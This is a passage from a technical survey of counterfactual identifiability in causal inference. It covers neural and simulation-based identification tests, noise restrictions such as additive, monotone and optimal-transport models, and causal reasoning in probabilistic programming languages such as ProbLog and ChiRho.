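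However, the test concerns only one set of data. If nobody in the trial had recovered without the treatment, the bounds on P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) would both be 0.7, but the query would still be unidentifiable in general. A query is identifiable only if its bounds coincide for every distribution that the diagram allows. Once we fix the number of values of each variable, this condition is decidable in principle, because finite noise lets us write it as a statement about polynomials over the real numbers. An algorithm by Alfred Tarski decides all such statements, but it is far too slow for any but tiny problems.

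Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, carry out the search with neural networks. Each observed variable gets a network that computes it from its parents and from noise that is uniform between 0 and 1. Variables share noise only where the diagram has bidirected edges. They prove that such networks can reproduce every counterfactual of any model with that diagram. Their algorithm, NeuralID, trains two copies of the networks to reproduce the available data, one minimizing the query and the other maximizing it. If the two values agree, it returns that value, and otherwise it reports failure.

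NeuralID is sound and complete given unlimited data, perfect optimisation and positivity. Completeness is defined more narrowly here than for ID, because Xia and colleagues compare only models that match the actual data. NeuralID can therefore correctly return an answer for a particular distribution even when ID fails.

In practice, training may stop before it reaches the extremes. The gap between the two copies is then too small, and the algorithm may declare an unidentifiable query identifiable. Xia and colleagues tested two ways of fitting the data on 32 combinations of query, diagram and available data. One maximised the likelihood of the data, and the other trained a second network to tell real data from generated data. The likelihood version did slightly better on identifiable queries but much worse on unidentifiable ones, which suggests a bias towards declaring queries identifiable.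 The other version was more accurate on average and, with enough samples, consistently estimated identifiable queries to within 0.05.

These methods assume nothing about the functions. Witty, Jensen and Mansinghka (2021), in *SBI*, test identifiability when a researcher does make such assumptions and writes them as a probabilistic program, that is, code whose random draws define a distribution over models. The method draws a model from the program and simulates data from it. It then looks for two models that both make the data likely and have effects as far apart as possible, by maximising

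log-likelihood of model 1 + log-likelihood of model 2 + λ × the distance between their effects,

where λ is a positive constant. It repeats this for many simulated data sets and applies a statistical test to the distances.

Witty and colleagues tried seven standard study designs, each with linear functions and with a flexible family of smooth functions called a Gaussian process. The method was right in all 14 cases, while two simpler methods each got at least one wrong. One design treats exactly the people whose score exceeds a threshold, so nobody with a high score goes untreated and positivity fails. With linear functions, the data from low scores determine what would happen to people with high scores if they were not treated, and the two models' effects agreed. With the flexible functions, the effects differed by 1.1 on average. ID uses only the diagram, so it cannot distinguish these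 cases.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best pair of models, since gradient search can get stuck. In the linear instrumental-variable design, which is identifiable, 14 of 5,000 runs ended with effects that were too far apart, and the statistical test discounted them. The method also requires a differentiable likelihood, which rules out many programs with discrete choices.

*Computational Identifiability* (2026) trains an estimator on data from models drawn from a prior, instead of searching for two extreme models. It counts a query as identifiable if the estimator's error is below a chosen tolerance with a chosen probability. An unidentifiable query can therefore pass if the prior makes the models that would refute identifiability rare. A query may also fail only because training did not find a good estimator.

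The experiments show how much the verdict can depend on these choices. One query was the effect of a treatment on a single person when an unobserved variable changes that effect. With 100 observations, half of them counterfactual pairs that show the same person with the opposite treatment, one network architecture explained 89% of the variation in the effect and another explained 47%. In some cases, estimates of this effect became substantially worse as the data set grew. Identifiability in the usual sense does not depend on the sample size or the estimator.

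## Restrictions on noise that make more counterfactuals identifiable

Suppose that X is 0 or 1, and that U is independent of X and uniform between 0 and 1. In model A, Y = X + U. In model B, Y = U when X = 0 and Y = 2 − U when X = 1. In both models, Y is uniform between 0 and 1 when X = 0 and uniform between 1 and 2 when X = 1, whether people choose X or an experimenter sets it, so no ordinary experiment can distinguish the models. For a person with X = 0 and Y = 0.2, U is 0.2 in both models, but under do(X=1) their Y would be 1.2 in model A and 1.8 in model B.

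This pair appears in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025). ID* fails on the question about this person because some models with the diagram X → Y give different answers to it. But a researcher may have reasons to rule out models like B. As with a restriction that excludes the parity models, the formulas of ID and ID* remain correct for the smaller class, but a failure no longer shows that a query is unidentifiable, because both algorithms are complete for the class of all models with the diagram and can be incomplete for a smaller one.

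### Additive noise

A model has additive noise if each variable is a function of its parents plus its own noise, as in Y = f(X) + U. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *CAFE* that if the noise variables in such a model are mutually independent and some regularity conditions hold, the data and the diagram determine every individual's counterfactual outcomes.

For X → Y, U is independent of X, so its average is the same at every value of X. The difference between the average Y at X = 1 and at X = 0 therefore equals f(1) − f(0), and this difference applies to everyone. In the example it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the person with Y = 0.2 would have had Y = 1.2 had X been 1.

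If the noise can depend on X, assuming that it is additive does not identify even the effect of an intervention. Suppose Y = 2X + U, with U independent of X. The model Y = X + U′, where U′ = X + U, also has additive noise and gives the same data, but in this model raising X by one unit raises Y by one instead of two.

The method gives wrong answers if a treatment affects people differently. Let Y = U when X = 0 and Y = 3U when X = 1. The averages are again 0.5 and 1.5, so a researcher who assumes additive noise would predict 1.2 for the person with Y = 0.2, but the correct answer is 0.6. The researcher could detect this mistake from the data, because additive noise implies that Y has the same spread at both values of X, and here the spread triples. Model B would pass this check, so the noise may not be additive even if the data fit that assumption perfectly.

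The researcher also needs the right diagram. Suppose X and Y are standard normal variables with correlation 0.5, and a person has X = 0 and Y = 0.2. If the diagram is X → Y, then Y = 0.5X + U, and under do(X=1) this person would have Y = 0.7. If it is Y → X, their Y would stay at 0.2. Both models have independent additive noise and fit the data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on synthetic examples to return a distribution over such answers, weighting each diagram by its probability. It had a lower error than all seven competing methods on six of seven benchmark data sets. Its error was still large on two of them, at 0.93 and 1.20, compared with 1.36 and 1.37 for predicting that the intervention changes nothing.

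### Monotone noise

Additive noise shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. A weaker restriction allows the shift to vary but keeps people in the same order. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove that observational data determine the counterfactual values of Y if two conditions hold:

- The noise in Y is independent of Y's parents.
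- The noise is a single number, and Y either strictly increases with it for every value of the parents or strictly decreases with it for every value.

A person then has the same rank in every world. Let F_x(y) be the share of people with X = x whose outcome is at most y. Someone with X = x and outcome y would have had, under do(x′), the outcome with the same rank among people with X = x′:

Y_x′ = F_x′⁻¹(F_x(y)).

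If U is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is U in one case and 3U in the other, a person with Y = 0.2 in the first case is at the 20th percentile. The 20th percentile in the second case is 0.6, which is that person's correct counterfactual outcome.

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives a proof that depends on the noise being independent of X. Suppose two models fit the same data, Y increases with the noise in both, and the noise in each is rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. For each x, an increasing function converts the noise in one model into the noise in the other. Because the noise is independent of X, it is uniform at every x in both models. The only increasing function that keeps a uniform variable uniform on the same interval is the identity, so the models give each person the same noise and the same counterfactuals. If the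 noise could depend on X, people at the 20th percentile of Y in two groups with different x might have different noise values.

The direction in which Y changes with U has to be the same for all values of the parents. Model B violates this condition because Y increases with U when X = 0 and decreases with U when X = 1. In the model Y = X + 1 − U, Y decreases with U at both values of X. The person with Y = 0.2 then has a U of 0.8 instead of 0.2, but their outcome under X = 1 would still have been 1.2, as in model A.

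In this theorem, Pearl's independence assumption restricts how the noise in Y relates to the other variables. It leaves open how Y_0 relates to Y_1, which monotonicity restricts.

No experiment on X and Y can test monotonicity in this setting, because for any continuous outcome distributions, the model Y = F_X⁻¹(U) with uniform U is monotone and reproduces them. The assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the subject. For example, it would be false for a painkiller that works only on the most severe kind of pain, if it left those patients with less pain than patients who started with mild pain.

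Strict monotonicity is of little use when Y is binary. The noise would also have only two values, and if they always mapped to the values of Y in the same order, treatment could have no effect on Y. The weaker assumption that raising one variable never lowers another is useful for binary Y, and *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) shows that it can turn a bound on a counterfactual probability into an exact value.

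### Bijective mechanisms and exogenous isomorphism

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues call a mechanism bijective if, for given values of the parents, each value of the variable comes from exactly one value of its noise. Anyone who knows the functions can then compute a person's noise from their observed variables. Mechanisms with additive or strictly monotone noise are bijective. So are those with location-scale noise, Y = l(X) + s(X)U with s always positive, and post-nonlinear noise, Y = h(g(X) + U) with h invertible.

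Model B is also bijective, so bijectivity alone is not enough to identify counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that two bijective models agree on all counterfactuals exactly when the same one-to-one function converts the noise of one into the noise of the other at every value of the parents. Replacing u with 1 − u at both values of X turns model A into Y = X + 1 − U, so those two models agree on all counterfactuals. Turning model A into model B requires leaving u alone when X = 0 and replacing it with 1 − u when X = 1, so no single function works and the two models disagree on some counterfactuals.

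Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend this idea to whole models, whether or not their mechanisms are bijective. Two acyclic models are exogenously isomorphic if the variables can be put in one causal order that suits both and there is a one-to-one function h_i for the noise of each variable V_i such that:

- Applying the functions h_i to the noise of model 1 gives the noise distribution of model 2.
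- For almost every noise value u_i and all values v of the observed variables, the function for V_i in model 2 gives the same result at h_i(u_i) as the function in model 1 gives at u_i.

Isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual, because matched noise values produce the same outcomes under every intervention. So to prove that all counterfactuals are identifiable within a class of models, it is enough to show that any two models in the class that agree on the data are isomorphic.

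A restriction on the functions can sometimes make up for dependent noise. In the diagram Z → X → Y with X ↔ Y, ID fails on P(y | do(x)). Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that observational data nevertheless determine the function for Y, up to differences that do not affect counterfactuals, if X and Z have finitely many values and the following conditions hold (along with some smoothness conditions):

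- Z is independent of the noise in Y.
- Y is strictly monotone in its noise, as above.
- Every noise value can occur with every value of X.
- Z has as many values as X and influences X strongly enough at every noise value.

For a binary treatment, the last condition means that Z must change the probability of treatment by at least some fixed amount at every noise value. In a trial that randomly encourages some patients to take a drug, the theorem does not apply if patients with certain noise values would refuse the drug regardless of encouragement. When the theorem's conditions hold, the effect is identifiable even though ID fails, so ID is incomplete for this class.

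### Outcomes with several components

An outcome may consist of several numbers, such as a patient's blood pressure and heart rate or the pixels of an image. If its noise also has several components, people have no natural ranking by noise. Suppose the noise is a pair of independent standard normal numbers. Rotating the pair does not change its distribution, so a model can rotate the noise of treated patients only and still fit the same data, but its counterfactuals can change. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that counterexamples of this general kind exist whenever the noise has several components and nothing further restricts the functions.

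One possible restriction is a triangular monotone model, which orders the components so that each depends on its own noise and that of earlier components, and always increases or always decreases with its own noise. Chen and Du prove that all triangular monotone models that fit the same data are isomorphic under three conditions: the noise terms of different variables are independent, the causal order is known, and the data have positive density everywhere. Every counterfactual is then identifiable from observational data and the causal order, without the full diagram.

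De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport instead. For given parent values, they take the function that converts the noise distribution into the outcome distribution while minimising the average squared distance between noise and outcome. Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that this function is essentially unique. It is also monotone, meaning that moving the noise in some direction never moves the outcome in the opposite direction. Their identification theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the parents and uniform on a cube, and that the outcome has a bounded, positive density on a bounded convex region.

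These restrictions can give different answers. Suppose that without a drug, blood pressure and heart rate are independent standard normal variables (in standard deviations from the average). With the drug, each has the same distribution as before, but their correlation is 0.6. A patient without the drug has blood pressure 1 and heart rate 0. Their values with the drug would be:

| Restriction | Blood pressure | Heart rate |
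|---|---|---|
| Triangular, blood pressure first | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Triangular, heart rate first | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport, noise with standard deviations 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Optimal transport, noise with standard deviations 2 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the drug does not change blood pressure and changes the heart rate to 0.6 times the blood pressure plus 0.8 times the old heart rate. All four models reproduce the results of any trial of the drug. The last two rows follow a construction in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026), which shows that the optimal transport answer depends on the assumed noise distribution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues fix the noise as uniform "without loss of generality". This does not limit how well the model can fit the data, but it affects the counterfactuals. Triangular models give the same answer for every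 noise distribution, but that answer depends on the order of the components.

Chen and Du checked their assumptions on 50 synthetic models with three to eight variables. With one of their network designs, the average counterfactual error was 0.46. It rose to 0.79 when they reversed the causal order, to 0.67 when they dropped the triangular form, and to 0.53 when they allowed dependent noise. The last increase is about as large as the statistical uncertainty.

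De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on points on ellipses. The noise sets the width and height of an ellipse, the parent is an angle, and the outcome is the point at that angle, so the counterfactuals are the other points on the same ellipse. With angles assigned at random, the average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier network from Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. A similar network without the optimal transport restriction had an error of only 2.30%, although the theory gives no guarantee for it.

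De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also generated counterfactual chest X-rays. Because no correct answers exist for these, they checked whether classifiers could still recognise the patient's attributes in the generated images. The accuracy score for race differed from its level on real images by 0.05 to 1.20 points, compared with 9 to 16 points for an earlier method, but errors in predicted age were larger than the earlier method's for every type of intervention. The researchers acknowledge that such checks do not show that the counterfactuals are right.

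### Mechanisms that change direction

In some mechanisms, the same noise can have opposite effects under different conditions. For example, a small disturbance can push an object left or right depending on where a robot touches it. Tan, Chen and Du (2026) try to cover such cases in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*. They compare Y = sgn(X)·U, where sgn(X) is the sign of X, with Y = U, where U is standard normal and independent of X. Both models give X and Y the same joint distribution because U and −U have the same distribution. However, a person with X = 1 and Y = y would have had −y under do(X=−1) in the first model and y in the second.

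Tan and colleagues replace monotonicity with two conditions. Each mechanism must be invertible, and the function that maps its noise to the noise of any other model that fits the data must not depend on the earlier variables. They prove that the second condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism for two invertible models that fit the same data.

This condition concerns all the models that fit the data, so a researcher cannot check it by examining one mechanism. Taken literally, it also rules out almost every model. In any model with continuous noise, reversing the order of the noise for some values of the earlier variables, as model B does, produces another model that fits the same data. The theorem therefore gives a requirement for identifiability but no assumption that satisfies it.

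Their neural network nevertheless predicted counterfactuals well in simulations. In 108 synthetic settings, its mean squared error was 0.16 for mechanisms that flip at a threshold and 0.10 for mechanisms that flip smoothly, compared with 0.73 and 0.59 for a monotone model. When several invertible models fit the data equally well, the data alone cannot explain this gain, so some of it presumably comes from the network's design and training penalties. For example, if the noise is skewed and the network's design only allows a mechanism to shift, stretch or reflect it, the data can reveal a reflection because it reverses the skew. In a simulated door-opening task, the network correctly predicted every counterfactual success or failure. In a pushing task, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

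### Data from several environments

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, use data from several environments, such as regions or countries, that share the same functions but have different noise distributions. They prove that data from a base environment and two others determine the diagram, the functions (up to harmless relabelling of the noise) and all counterfactuals. They assume that the noise variables are independent within each environment, that the functions from noise to observed variables are smooth and invertible, and that the noise distribution of every variable differs enough between environments.

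The proof compares log densities across environments. The functions contribute the same term to each log density, so subtracting one from another cancels that term. The result depends on how the noise distributions differ, and a series of independence tests on it reveals the causal order.

The extra environments mainly help to identify the diagram. If the causal order is known and the noise ranges over a connected region, smoothness already prevents Y from switching between increasing and decreasing in the noise. To switch, Y would have to pass through a point where the noise has no effect, and the function would not be smoothly invertible there. Such models are therefore triangular and monotone, so their counterfactuals are identifiable from one environment by Chen and Du's result.

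The theorem does not apply if the functions themselves differ, for instance if a minimum wage affects employment differently in two states. It also does not apply if some variable's noise has the same distribution everywhere, though Montagna and Locatello show that a researcher can detect this from the data.

### Using covariates to test the assumption

A covariate that is informative about a person's noise can help distinguish models that agree on every overall result. In the opening example, suppose researchers assign X at random and 75% of older people have U below 0.5. Among older people with X = 1, model A implies that 75% have Y below 1.5, and model B implies that 25% do, so the data can rule out one of the models. This would not work if U were merely closer to 0.5 among older people, equally often above and below it, because the two models would then agree in every age group.

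Braun and colleagues generalise this. They assume that the covariate V affects the outcome only through the noise, and that the noise is independent of the treatment given V. A function from untreated to treated outcomes then fits the data if and only if it applies a smooth, invertible transformation followed by the true function. The transformation must leave the distribution of untreated outcomes unchanged at every value of V. In the example, replacing y with 1 − y is such a transformation if age has only the symmetric effect.

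The more the distributions vary with V, the fewer such transformations exist. If the noise is independent of V and the outcome has at least two components, any outcome is a possible counterfactual for every person. If the outcome has d components, d + 1 sufficiently different values of V can be enough to leave only one function, which identifies the counterfactuals. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional outcome and a covariate that indicates roughly which sector of the plane the noise lies in. With one sector, the counterfactual could be anywhere in the plane. With two sectors there were two possible answers, and with four there was one.

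The same idea can be used to test restrictions such as triangular monotonicity. The researcher computes each person's noise from the assumed functions and checks whether it is independent of the treatment given V. If the noise is not independent, the assumed functions are wrong or V affects the outcome in some other way. If it is independent, the assumed functions may still differ from the true ones by one of the transformations above. Without variation in V, the test has no power to reject any of these restrictions.

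Braun and colleagues applied the test to a randomised trial of HIV drugs, using 532 patients who took zidovudine alone and 522 who took it with didanosine. The outcome was the patient's counts of two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8, after 20 weeks, and V was the same counts before treatment, divided into nine groups. The test did not reject triangular models in either order or the optimal transport model, with p-values between 0.85 and 0.92. It strongly rejected a model that reflected the noise of patients on the combination, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

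To measure the test's sensitivity, they also rotated the noise of one group by various angles. The test rejected rotations of 30 degrees or more but none of 10 degrees or less. The triangular and optimal transport models differed by less than 7 degrees in the respect that the test can detect, so it could not distinguish them. The choice made little difference for most patients, with predictions typically differing by 0.15 standard deviations. Under all three models, adding didanosine would raise the CD4 count of almost every patient.

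## Probabilistic programs with a fixed set of variables

A probabilistic program is code that makes random draws, so repeated runs produce a distribution over its variables. The code also determines what happens under an intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, give two models that can be written as two-line programs. The first flips a fair coin for X and copies X into Y, while the second flips the coin for Y and copies Y into X. Both programs produce the same distribution, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 every time in the first and only half the time in the second.

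### Known programs and unknown ones

Anyone who has the program can answer causal questions without an identification algorithm. For an intervention, they change the line that assigns X so that it sets X to a constant, then run the program. For a counterfactual, they keep only the random draws consistent with what happened, make the same change, and rerun the program on those draws.

*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game. A player picks a number, a program draws a whole number ω from 0 to 6 with equal probability, and the player wins if the two numbers differ by at most 1. Suppose the player picked 1 and lost. Then ω was 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the player had picked 4, they would have won when ω was 3, 4 or 5, so the probability that they would have won is 3/4.

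The identification problem arises when a researcher does not have the program's code. Suppose the researcher knows only that the choice influences the result, and has data from every possible experiment, which show that picking 1 and picking 4 each win 3/7 of the time. These data are consistent with any answer to the counterfactual query from 0 to 3/4, so ID* fails on it.

### Why the results for ID carry over

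The theorems about ID concern structural causal models. They extend to programs that meet four conditions:

- The program has a finite list of observed variables and assigns each of them once, always in the same order.
- Each assignment uses only earlier variables and random draws.
- The draws are independent of one another.
- Every run ends with probability 1, including runs in which an intervention sets some of the variables.

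The last condition has to mention interventions because a program might contain a loop that ends only if X is 0. If X is always 0 in normal runs, the problem would appear only when an experimenter set X to 1.

Under these conditions, each assignment is a function of earlier variables and draws, so the program is a structural causal model with the draws as its noise. Its diagram has an arrow from X to Y if the code for Y uses X, and a bidirected edge between two variables if their assignments use the same draw. Replacing the assignment to X with a constant x is the intervention do(x). Given positivity, ID's formulas hold in every model with this diagram, including the program, even if more than two assignments use the same draw.

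Completeness needs a separate argument, because a smaller class of models can make more effects identifiable. When ID fails, the parity construction produces two models that fit everything the researcher knows but give different answers. Both consist of coin flips, xor operations and rare random flips, so they can be written as programs in any ordinary programming language. Even a language whose only random operation is a fair coin flip is enough, since three extra coins all land heads with probability 1/8, and that event can trigger the rare flip. ID is therefore complete for programs of this kind.

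Ibeling and Icard reach a related result through logic. They give axioms for reasoning about probabilities under interventions and prove them complete for both structural causal models and a class of programs. They then state that if a set of assumptions determines a formula for an effect, one can derive the formula from the axioms and the instances of rules 2 and 3 of do-calculus that follow from the assumptions. This can hold only for assumptions that come from a diagram. For example, assuming that P(y | do(x)) is 1/2 determines the effect, but no instance of the two rules leads to that number.

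### Programs that refute counterfactual queries

The two models that showed P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) is not identifiable use only coin flips and xor, so they are also probabilistic programs. Ibeling and Icard use a similar pair to show that counterfactual statements can distinguish models that no experiment can distinguish.

The completeness proof for ID* covers other queries by extending and merging such pairs. Instead of checking whether one can program each resulting model, we can use a general argument:

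1. Take any two models that share a diagram with finite-valued variables, agree on all experiments and disagree on a query. By Zhang and colleagues' theorem, both have counterparts with finitely many noise values.
2. Each function is then a finite table, and the only real numbers left are the noise probabilities. Keep the tables and treat these probabilities as unknowns. The requirements that the models agree on the experiments, satisfy positivity and disagree on the query become polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients.
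3. If such a system has a solution in real numbers, it also has one in algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. Ibeling and Icard use the same fact in their completeness proof. A computer can calculate algebraic numbers to any precision, so a program can draw noise values with exactly these probabilities.

The result is a pair of programs that shows the query is not identifiable. Knowing that a model is a program therefore does not make any additional queries about finite-valued variables identifiable, so ID* stays complete too. More queries can become identifiable if the language restricts the functions, for example to linear ones.

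### What a random operation leaves open

Suppose a line of code makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.3 if X is 0 and with probability 0.6 if X is 1. In one run, X was 0 and Y was 1. Would Y have been 1 if X had been 1? The answer depends on how the computer makes the draw:

| How the program draws Y | Probability that Y would have been 1 |
|---|---|
| One number u between 0 and 1, with Y = 1 if u is below 0.3 (for X = 0) or below 0.6 (for X = 1) | 1 |
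| A separate number for each value of X | 0.6 |
| One number u, with Y = 1 if u is below 0.3 (for X = 0) or above 0.4 (for X = 1) | 0 |

All three versions give the same results in every experiment, so choosing among them does not affect ID. ID* fails on this query. When it returns a formula for another query, the formula is correct for all three versions, provided that different lines of code use different draws.

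*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes the same problem with more than two outcomes. In its example, an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program can draw an outcome by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and checking where a random number falls. If outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. The intervention would then have led to outcome 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Reordering the segments can therefore change the counterfactuals without changing the output distribution.

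Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the intervention made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules this out. The outcome can change from i to j only if the intervention multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Gumbel-max sampling is one mechanism that satisfies this condition. It adds independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the outcome with the largest total. With the same noise under the intervention, outcome 2 would have occurred again in 77% of cases and outcome 4 in the other 23%. For a binary treatment and outcome, stability implies monotonicity, as in the first row of the table.

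No data can show that a real process works this way, but the assumption can still help people find cases to examine. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on 1,000 of them. Standard evaluation methods rated the policy above the simulated doctors, although it was actually worse. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the Gumbel-max model, would most likely have lived under the policy. One such patient's record revealed the flaw, because the policy would have stopped treatment despite dangerously low glucose, a variable the model omitted.

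*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mechanism to find what sentence a language model would have produced if someone had modified the model but kept the sampling noise the same. Another sampling method with the same word probabilities could give a different sentence.

### Branches and shared seeds

A diagram includes an arrow or bidirected edge if any branch of the program needs it, so it can hide independences that hold in only some branches. Suppose a clinic assigns treatment by coin flip on half of all days. On the other days, doctors treat exactly the severe cases, who are half of the patients, but nobody records severity. The recovery rates are:

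| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If S is the type of day, X the treatment and Y recovery, the diagram is S → X → Y with X ↔ Y, and the ID algorithm fails to identify the effect of X. But on coin-flip days the code for X does not read severity, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, S = coin-flip day), and anyone who knows about the branch can identify the effect. The probability of recovery is 0.7 with treatment and 0.5 without. Across all days, 60% of treated and 65% of untreated patients recover, which would suggest that the treatment does harm.

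ID's completeness is a claim about all programs that share the diagram, and most of these have no branch that assigns treatment at random. A researcher who has read the code knows more about the program than the diagram shows.

The function for a single variable can contain branches, as in the clinic, so Tavares and colleagues go too far in describing causal graphs as equivalent to programs without branches or loops. Branches that change the list or order of variables cause more trouble. If a program records a test result only when someone orders the test, adding the value "no result" keeps the list fixed, but a positive result then never occurs without a test, which violates positivity. If one branch computes Y from X and another computes X from Y, the diagram contains a cycle even though no single run does, so ID does not apply.

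Computers usually generate all their random numbers from one starting number, the seed. Modeled literally, the seed would be an exogenous variable shared by every function that uses randomness. The diagram would then have a bidirected edge between every two variables computed by those functions, and ID would fail to identify the effect of any of them on its children. Programmers instead treat the generated numbers as independent draws, which works well for estimating probabilities.

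Rerunning an edited program with the same seed can give wrong counterfactuals. Suppose the program makes an additional draw whenever X is 1, and X was 1 in the original run. Under do(X=0), the program skips that draw, so every later draw gets a different random number, and even variables that X does not influence can change. To avoid this, each draw has to be tied to a particular line of code.

### How existing systems treat noise

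In Tavares and colleagues' language, Omega_C, each independent draw has a fixed position in a list, ω, and every random variable is a function of ω. The actual and hypothetical runs use the same list. The built-in yes-or-no draw compares a number in ω with the required probability, so in the example with 0.3 and 0.6, Y would certainly have been 1. If a programmer wrote a separate independent draw for each value of X, the probability that Y would have been 1 would be 0.6. The do operator re-evaluates everything that depends on X, directly or indirectly. Tavares and colleagues prove that this operator is not shorthand for other operations in the language.

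ProbLog is a language of logical rules in which all randomness comes from independent random facts, each true with a stated probability. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, interpret these facts as exogenous variables and the rules as functions. This requires the rules to have exactly one solution for every combination of random facts and every intervention, as they always do if they contain no loops. An intervention deletes the rules for a variable and sets its value. For counterfactuals, they build a twin network, with two copies of the rules and one set of random facts. They prove that this method gives the same answers as the corresponding causal model.

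In their example, a sprinkler runs with probability 0.7 in spring and summer and never otherwise. It rains with probability 0.1 in spring and summer and 0.6 otherwise. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road slippery. Suppose we see that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. If the sprinkler had been off, the road would have been slippery with probability 0.1, because the sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, so it must be one of those seasons.

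The way a programmer writes a rule can unintentionally determine the answer to a counterfactual query. The program uses one random fact for rain in spring and summer and another for the rest of the year. If it rained in spring, the probability that it would have rained in autumn is therefore 0.6. Suppose the autumn rule instead made it rain if either the spring fact or a new fact with probability 5/9 is true. The probability of rain in autumn would still be 0.6, but rain in spring would imply rain in autumn.

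*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) avoids copying the program by deleting the rules for the intervened variable and replacing it with a fixed value wherever other rules use it. In their experiments, this reduced inference time by about 35% compared with Kiesel and colleagues' method. Habib and colleagues also object that the two-copy method depends on untestable cross-world assumptions. Within a known program, however, the random facts are independent by definition, so the objection matters only if someone claims that the program describes the real world. Because the shorter program has only one copy of each variable, it cannot by itself represent both the actual state of the road and its state under the intervention.

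The paper's text describes the two copies as sharing their random facts, but the two-copy algorithm as printed gives each copy its own. Run that way, the algorithm would ignore the evidence and return 0.35, the overall probability of rain, for the sprinkler question instead of 0.1.

ChiRho, a library from the Basis Research Institute, adds causal operations to the probabilistic language Pyro, which does not give users access to the noise behind its draws. According to Basis' *Design Notes*, this is why variables downstream of an intervention get independent draws in each world by default. Suppose Y is normally distributed around X with standard deviation 1, and we observe X = 0 and Y = 0.8. Under do(X=1), the default produces a new draw centred on 1. Even under do(X=0), which changes nothing, it draws a new value for Y, whereas in a structural causal model Y would stay 0.8.

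A user can share the noise by writing Y as X plus a standard normal draw, or by having Pyro rewrite it this way. Under do(X=1), Y is then 1.8. An undated proposal for ChiRho, the *Exogenation Design Document*, would do this automatically, but it notes that one program is consistent with many structural models. For example, Y could equal X plus the noise when X is 0 and X minus the noise when X is 1. The distributions would be the same, but the counterfactual value would be 0.2 instead of 1.8.

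### Programs with unknown parameters

Researchers also write programs that draw a model's parameters from a prior distribution and update them on data. Such a program returns an estimate even if the data do not determine the effect. Witty and colleagues discuss a linear model in which an unobserved U influences both a treatment T and an outcome Y. For example, let U be normal with variance 1, and let T be U plus independent noise of variance 1. Two models for Y are:

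- Y = T + noise of variance 3, so the effect of raising T by one unit is 1.
- Y = 2U + noise of variance 1, so the effect is 0.

In both models, T has variance 2, Y has variance 5, and their covariance is 2, so the two models generate data with the same distribution. If the prior makes the first model twice as likely as the second, it remains twice as likely after any number of observations.

Their test searches for such pairs by simulation. It requires only that the data determine the effect to within a chosen margin for a chosen share of the models drawn from the prior. The usual definition of identifiability requires a share of 100% and a margin of zero. Witty and colleagues recommend do-calculus wherever it applies, because it is fast, has strong guarantees and needs few extra assumptions.

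Simulation is useful when identification depends on something the diagram leaves out. For example, suppose researchers observe each person several times in a within-subjects design, and a person's unobserved traits affect both treatment and outcome every day. The diagram has a bidirected edge between treatment and outcome, so ID fails. But if the outcome is linear and the traits add the same amount each day, subtracting one day's outcome from another's cancels that amount. We can then find the effect of the treatment from these differences, as long as the treatment varies from day to day for unrelated reasons.

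## Turing machines and programs with an unbounded number of variables

Some programs create variables as they run, so no fixed list includes all of them. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) gives the example of a radar screen that shows blips from an unknown number of aircraft. Someone who sees the blips might ask whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100. A model that can answer such questions needs, for every n, a variable for the position of the nth aircraft, with the value "undefined" when there are fewer than n aircraft.

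To cover all such programs, Ibeling and Icard treat them as Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape and can run any algorithm.

### Machines that read coin flips

*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) builds on earlier work by Icard. A probabilistic simulation model is a deterministic Turing machine with access to a second tape of independent fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. The observed variables are squares on the machine's own tape. The coin flips are the only source of randomness, so they are the machine's exogenous variables.

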